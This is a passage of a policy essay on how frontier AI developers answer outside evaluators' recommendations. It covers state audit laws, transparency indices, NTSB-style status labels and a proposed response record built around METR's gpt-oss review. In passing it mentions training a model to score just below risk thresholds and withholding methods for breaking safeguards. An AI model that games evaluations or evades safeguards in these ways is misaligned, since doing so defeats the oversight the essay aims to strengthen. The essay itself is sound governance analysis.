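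Many of the reviews that matter most for safety may also fall outside these laws. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 measured what the model could do, so it probably wouldn't count. California currently regulates these audits but doesn't require frontier developers to buy them, so demand may come from Illinois instead.

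### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and is the only one of the three states to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law generally takes effect and 1 January 2028 as the date for audits and transparency reporting. The statute applies the 2028 date to the audits and the safety framework but gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so developers may want to have those reports ready before then.

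The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summary of third-party involvement as New York's law. It adds that the summaries must be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare. It also adds a requirement that large developers hire an outsider every year to check whether they have complied with the section on safety frameworks and transparency.

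The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. If there are deviations, the report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes for compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. No other rule in the table makes an outsider's recommendations public.

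These recommendations are about compliance, however. Suppose a developer's framework says that outside biologists will review its biology tests before each release. If the developer skipped the review, the auditor should report the deviation and might recommend that the developer require a signed copy of the biologists' report before approving any release. Readers would see that recommendation. But if the review took place and the biologists advised replacing a weak test, the developer could ignore them and still comply, and the auditor would have no duty to mention their advice.

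The same limit applies to METR's unresolved request that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. In Illinois, a developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to defining and assessing its thresholds. An auditor could object if OpenAI left this out, but would find it harder to object if OpenAI described a "holistic process" without giving the scores, since the Act only requires a description of the approach.

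Illinois's redaction rules are better for readers than the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which set no limits on OpenAI's reasons for refusing publication. An Illinois developer may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so it can't redact something just because it is embarrassing. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. State officials normally receive the redacted report too, so if a developer wrongly redacts a recommendation, the officials who could object may not know what it was.

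An auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These conditions resemble those of OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood. The restrictions are tolerable for checking whether a company followed a procedure, but they would make it difficult to reanalyse data.

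The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so someone will have to decide whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts.

After publication, the developer doesn't have to reply to the auditor. The next year's audit partly makes up for this, because its report should reveal any deviation the developer hasn't corrected. The attorney general can also seek the same maximum penalties as in New York if the developer doesn't comply with its own framework. But the developer could go years without answering a recommendation that goes beyond what the Act requires.

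Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must let staff who work on critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously. It must then give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on "the actions taken by the large frontier developer in response". The Act doesn't require developers to respond in this way to the auditor or any other outside reviewer.

The Act also protects these employees if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. An employee in the position of the three whom OpenAI dismissed in October might be protected for reporting a concern to the attorney general's office, but could not count on this provision for reporting it to METR. New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

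Other states may adopt audit requirements like Illinois's. A New York State Senate bill would have third parties verify whether developers follow their frameworks. A company could choose to follow a federal law instead of the Illinois rules, but only if Illinois officials designate that law as meeting several conditions, including independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 falls far short of that standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that they had agreed to an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores its auditor breaks only a public promise. OpenAI has nonetheless cited it as a reason for its embedded assessments, so the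 accord may have some effect on what companies do.

### What the company comparisons measure

Researchers and campaigners also score AI companies against one another, which could put pressure on developers where the law doesn't. Three such comparisons use different evidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by a Stanford-led team, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use. The average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The best-known frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished in the middle. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, so it doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

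Companies score higher on an index of this kind by disclosing more, whatever the disclosures reveal. This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, but a company can earn points for publishing information about a risk evaluation without showing that the evaluation changed anything.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks. Its 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. Almost no company set numerical limits on the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

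SaferAI grades documents, so its scores don't measure whether a company does what it promises. Someone who read only Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, couldn't tell how the company treats its reviewers' advice. The grades should become more informative once New York and Illinois can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, because making a promise will then carry a financial risk.

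The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade companies. The experts use public documents and a survey that the companies complete, and the Summer 2026 survey includes questions on external testing. A survey can reveal facts that no company has published, such as how much access testers received. But the companies are describing their own conduct, and the employee who fills in the survey may not know about all the advice that reviewers gave a research team.

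None of the three is designed to track what the developer decided about each of the reviewer's recommendations. The gpt-oss review suggests that adding a survey question about this wouldn't be enough. OpenAI could have answered that it adopted 11 out of 22 outside recommendations, and without METR's conflicting account, a scorer would have had no reason to doubt the number. A developer could also earn a high percentage by accepting many easy suggestions and rejecting the one that might have delayed a release.

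## What a useful public response to recommendations would contain

A useful response would list each recommendation with the developer's answer to it, because the percentage adopted can hide one important refusal among many easy acceptances. Several groups have proposed standards for outside reviews of AI developers, but these standards mostly cover who the reviewers are, what they can see and what they may publish. They contain much less about what a developer does after receiving the advice.

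### What existing proposals cover

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, described its members' practices in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments. The Forum groups these assessments much as OpenAI does, but also includes repeating the developer's own tests. It wants assessors to have independent judgement, but recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary".

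The Forum says effective assessments also produce "actionable recommendations", but it doesn't ask developers to publish them or say what they decided about them. It notes that methodology reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change its tests. That is sound advice, but early review makes a reviewer's influence harder to see, because outsiders usually read only about the finished tests.

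Evaluators have set their own minimum terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The first version of its standard, AEF-1, is dated 4 December 2025 in the references of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. These terms help readers decide how far to trust a review, but they don't show what the developer did with it.

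*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the most demanding terms on access. Before a review begins, evaluators would agree on rights to see what the developer's senior staff see when they do similar risk assessments. It also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. Those notes also matter for tracking advice, since they may be the only record outside the company of what a reviewer asked for and when.

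*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to covering developers' responses. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wrote it with co-authors including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not all the co-authors endorse every claim. It proposes that each audit report state its scope, the reasons for any exclusions, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and recommendations for fixing problems. The company's board would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the reviewer relies on the developer's attestation.

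Under this proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to preliminary conclusions. Auditors would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so readers could see each objection and how the auditor handled it. If METR and Anthropic had worked this way, the public might have seen more of the private answers that led METR to withdraw criticisms. But a company's reply to a draft doesn't show what the company did later. If an auditor recommends a new test in March and the company adds it in June, a record that closes in April won't include the change.

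Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. Auditors at the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth, which is not yet feasible, could rule out significant deception. The same distinction would be useful for individual recommendations, because a claim that the developer made a change is stronger if the reviewer has seen the change than if the developer only reported it.

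### Two systems that track recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It can't order them to comply. However, the Board decides the status of each recommendation itself, so recipients don't grade their own responses. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the labels, including these:

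| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans an action that would comply |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is acting too slowly, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the Board had envisaged |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient completed an action that complies |
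| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient did something else that meets the objective |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the Board expects nothing from further discussion; also used for missed deadlines |

When a recipient refuses a recommendation, the NTSB keeps it open for as long as it thinks it can change the recipient's mind. If the Board closes the recommendation after that, its status remains on the public record as unacceptable. The Board also reviews earlier recommendations after new accidents. In its report on the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight, it changed the status of several earlier recommendations to unacceptable and replaced two of them, both from 2003, with a new one.

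The law requires some recipients of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendations to respond. One is PHMSA, the federal agency that regulates pipelines and hazardous cargo, according to its *NTSB Safety Recommendations*. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a similar system. If the CSB receives no response within 270 days, it gives the recommendation the same status as one the recipient disputes.

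NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. Acceptable outcomes made up 88% of those 76 closures. This percentage leaves out recommendations that are still open, so it isn't the share of the Board's recommendations that recipients follow. The Board can take many years to close a recommendation. Of eight closures that the NTSB (2019) announced in July 2019, two concerned recommendations from 2009 and one concerned a recommendation from 2004.

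The individual entries are more informative. Six of those eight recommendations ended with an acceptable result or better, one ended with unacceptable action, and the NTSB replaced the other with a newer recommendation. It listed the failed recommendation by number alongside the successful ones. The NTSB also credits its advice with specific changes, such as better inspection criteria in the maintenance guidance for the DHC-3, a small propeller aircraft. It may overstate its influence, but a sceptic knows which document to check.

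Meta created the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. Meta has committed to answering the recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, and chooses its own label for each answer, such as implementing the recommendation fully or in part, or taking no further action. The Board keeps a separate tally, which distinguishes changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from changes that Meta only reports. If Meta rejects a recommendation, the Board can criticise the refusal or repeat the recommendation in a later case, but it can't force the company to comply.

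Meta also has a label for work that it says it already does, and AI developers need one too. OpenAI may have started on TroubleshootingBench before the gpt-oss reviewers wrote to the company. If so, neither "adopted" nor "rejected" would be accurate. Companies could use such a label to dismiss advice, which is one reason for the reviewer to keep a separate tally.

AI companies could probably copy Meta's arrangement more easily than the NTSB's. The NTSB is a permanent federal agency, whereas METR or Apollo typically works on a review for only a few weeks or months. With two labels, the developer can still describe its own decision, and the reviewer needs only the right to add its own verdict.

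The NTSB's labels are still worth using because they cover cases that "adopted" and "rejected" don't. One gpt-oss reviewer objected to ProtocolQA as an imperfect test of troubleshooting, and OpenAI kept it but also used TroubleshootingBench. If the new test dealt with the reviewer's concern, the NTSB's label "acceptable alternate action" would fit, and "rejected" would be too harsh. Nobody has published the reviewer's opinion on whether it did, so outsiders can't tell.

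### A response record

A response record would have one entry for each recommendation, with eight fields. Most of them address problems that arose in earlier reviews.

The entry should begin with the recommendation in the reviewer's own words, because a summary can change its meaning. Even METR's own post on gpt-oss words one recommendation inconsistently, asking for clear criteria for "High capability" in one place and "High risk" in another. The two differ because a very capable model with strong safeguards may pose little risk. The reviewer should also set the urgency of each recommendation when submitting it. If OpenAI and METR had agreed on a numbered list with fixed urgency labels, their totals for gpt-oss would have been much easier to reconcile.

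The next three fields are the developer's decision, the reason for it, and evidence of the change. The evidence might be a page in the system card or the name of a person outside the company who has seen the new test. The reviewer's verdict comes next, in a separate field from the developer's decision so that neither overwrites the other.

The record should give the dates of the recommendation, the decision and the verdict, because they help show whether the recommendation had any influence. For example, OpenAI announced security controls before the Hugging Face investigation began, which helps rule out the investigation as the reason for them. The last field states what the developer or reviewer withheld, at whose request and why.

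The table applies these fields to METR's request for clear "High" criteria, using what OpenAI and METR have published.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Clear criteria for classifying models as High capability", with a justification for them and for including ProtocolQA |
| Urgency | High, according to METR |
| Decision | Implemented, according to OpenAI |
| Reason | OpenAI decides through a holistic process, and says ProtocolQA measures error detection that its other tests could not |
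| Evidence of the change | A definition of High in words and an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench; no public rule for weighing the tests together |
| Reviewer's verdict | Partially addressed; METR's task was to judge whether the justifications were clear, not whether they were valid |
| Dates | Recommendation: before the release, exact date unpublished. OpenAI's decision: published 5 August 2025. METR's verdict: October 2025 |
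| Withheld | OpenAI's internal thresholds, its reasons for them and its pre-registration procedure: no public explanation. METR's comparison with an earlier draft: OpenAI considers drafts confidential |

The table shows at a glance that the developer and the reviewer disagree about the status. Without it, a reader would have to compare OpenAI's card with a post METR published two months later. The last row shows that OpenAI explained why it wanted the comparison with the draft removed but not why it keeps the thresholds private. Under the NTSB's definitions, the request would probably count as open with an unacceptable response, since METR raised it a second time and still hopes OpenAI will let outsiders examine the thresholds.

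OpenAI could complete this entry without publishing any thresholds. It might say that it fixed them on a certain date, will show them to METR before the next evaluation, and keeps them private so that nobody can train a model to score just below them. Readers could then assess that reason, though some would reject it.

The developer should also state once, at the top of the record, any limits it placed on the advice. For gpt-oss, one limit was that OpenAI had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days. A reader who didn't know this might assume that nobody asked for a laboratory study because nobody thought one was necessary.

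### Why adoption percentages mislead

The percentage of recommendations a developer adopts depends heavily on how they are counted. Suppose a reviewer makes six recommendations. Four are easy, such as correcting a chart or describing the test settings more fully. Two are hard: running a laboratory study with novices, and postponing the release until someone has retested the safeguards. If the developer accepts only the four easy ones, its adoption rate is 67% when all six count equally, and lower when the hard ones count for more.

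Now suppose the developer splits the advice about test settings into five recommendations, covering the prompts, the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools and the model version. It then rules the two hard recommendations out of scope because they would take too long. Finally, it brings in a second reviewer, who wants it to drop a test that the first reviewer now asks it to keep, and it keeps the test. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

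| Change in the counting | Adopted | Total | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six recommendations | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| One easy recommendation becomes five | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Developer excludes the two hard recommendations | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Two reviewers disagree about a test | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The developer does the same work in all four cases. It runs no laboratory study and releases the model on schedule, yet its adoption rate varies from 67% to 100%. In the last row, the rate falls only because the developer asked for a second opinion, which it should be encouraged to do. A reviewer can also distort the rate by splitting a difficult request into five parts, which could make the developer look much more stubborn than it was.

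All three effects could have influenced the figures for gpt-oss. OpenAI limited the scope of the advice, the reviewers apparently disagreed about ProtocolQA, and the published totals don't match. Readers can therefore learn little from "11 of 22" about how well OpenAI responded, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI manipulated the numbers.

Weighting each recommendation by its urgency would help a little, but the result would then depend on who assigned the urgency. A developer could more usefully report how many urgent recommendations it refused, how often the reviewer disputes its account, and how long the oldest urgent recommendation has been open. People could manipulate these numbers too, but a reader who doubted one could check the entries behind it.

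### Objections to publishing responses

Some recommendations would be dangerous to publish. If a biologist tells a developer that its simulated attack left out an important kind of training data, a real attacker could use that information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, but allows for such cases. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), evaluators would practise "selective disclosure" and withhold things like biological datasets and methods for breaking safeguards. Withholding test material also keeps it out of future training data, where it would spoil the test.

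A developer can apply the same principle to a single entry by removing the dangerous detail and still publishing the urgency, its decision and the fact that it withheld something for safety. Most of the gpt-oss recommendations that OpenAI and METR have described would not need this. For example, a request to say who the human experts were would not help an attacker. Security flaws are harder to handle, because even a vague description might help someone find one that the developer hasn't fixed. For these, the developer could publish a dated placeholder and fill it in after the repair. The date would let readers question a placeholder that was still there a year later.

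Companies also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and did not seek approval over the full text. The worry has some basis, since a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk.

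Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are a promising way to handle this. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, apart from a few categories such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive, without revealing the redacted content. The same rule would work for a developer's record of its responses to recommendations. A recommendation may well mention a secret training method, but the developer's refusal of an urgent recommendation is rarely a trade secret in itself.

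Writing these answers should not delay releases much, because a developer that takes advice seriously has to decide on each recommendation anyway. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining recommendations, so it had already done much of the work for a public list. If recommendations can be marked "open", a developer can also publish a plan first and the result later.

Developers should answer urgent recommendations before the release, because those recommendations are meant to inform the decision to release. For the others, 30 days seems reasonable, since Illinois will give developers that long to publish an auditor's report. The 270 days that the CSB allows would be too long, because AI companies may replace a model within months. The developer should also be able to publish its answers without waiting for the reviewer's verdicts, and the reviewer should be able to add them without the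 developer's agreement. Otherwise either could delay the public record by disputing a recommendation's status.

Reviewers might soften their advice if they knew the public would read it. The Hugging Face investigators had felt a similar pressure, and payment can add to it. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when a fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on a favourable report. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help to start. Reviewers would then depend less on any single company's money, but they would still need each company's permission to see its models.

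Publicity can also make advice better. A reviewer risks very little by giving weak advice in private, but other experts can read a public list and ask why it omits an obvious test. Reviewers still need room to ask naive questions and suggest half-formed ideas, so the public record should contain only the recommendations they formally submit. A developer could exploit this rule by pressing a reviewer to keep awkward advice informal. A reviewer with the right to publish its own list could resist more easily, but some pressure would remain.

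The hardest objection to answer is that public responses might lead developers to invite less advice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as "a lopsided power dynamic". Publishing refusals also exposes a company to criticism it would avoid by keeping its reviewers' advice secret. OpenAI, for example, was criticized for the reasons it gave in the gpt-oss case.

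One solution is to require any developer that cites an outside review as evidence that a model is safe to publish its response record for that review. A company could still seek private advice, but it couldn't use the reviewer's name to reassure the public while concealing what the reviewer wanted changed. Large developers couldn't easily avoid this requirement by not mentioning the review, since California already requires them to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. It would also help if all the leading companies adopted the rule together, so that the most open one didn't look worse than its rivals.

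Developers also have their own reasons to keep inviting reviewers. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, told NPR that evaluations can guide repeated testing and fixing before a company decides whether to release a model. A company that stopped inviting reviewers would lose specialist knowledge it may not have in-house. But none of this would prevent a developer from quietly holding two reviews a year instead of five. Only a duty to hold reviews could prevent that, and the European code is the closest to such a duty so far.

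### What publication alone can't settle

A developer can do several of these things without anyone else's help:

- publish every formal recommendation in the reviewer's words
- answer each one, with a reason and a date
- state the limits it placed on the advice
- mark what it withheld and explain why
- explain how it counted, if it gives a total

These steps would be a large improvement, but a careless or dishonest developer could take all of them and still mislead people. It could leave out a recommendation, describe a token change as full adoption or use trade secrets as an excuse, so someone outside the company has to check for these problems.

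The reviewer can do part of this work because it has its own copy of the advice and can tell whether the list is complete. It can also say whether a change meets its request. It needs a contract that lets it publish a correction without the developer's approval. It also needs access after the review ends, because many changes happen later, like the patches that followed OpenAI's summer pilot.

Reviewers may be too attached to their own ideas to judge a developer's response neutrally. The NTSB has the same problem when it decides whether others have followed its recommendations. Publishing the developer's reason next to the reviewer's verdict reduces this problem, because readers can side with the developer if its argument is better.

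Readers can't judge a passage they can't see, so disputes over withheld material need a third party to settle them. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a system for reporting flaws in AI models that included an adjudication process. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements about redactions until a standard-setting body exists that could handle them. They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to protect it from capture.

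Such a body would mainly supervise auditors, so somebody would still have to track individual recommendations for years, as the NTSB does. A public agency could do this for the most serious ones. Until one does, the reviewer who made the recommendation is probably the best person to judge the developer's response, if the developer lets them return to check it.
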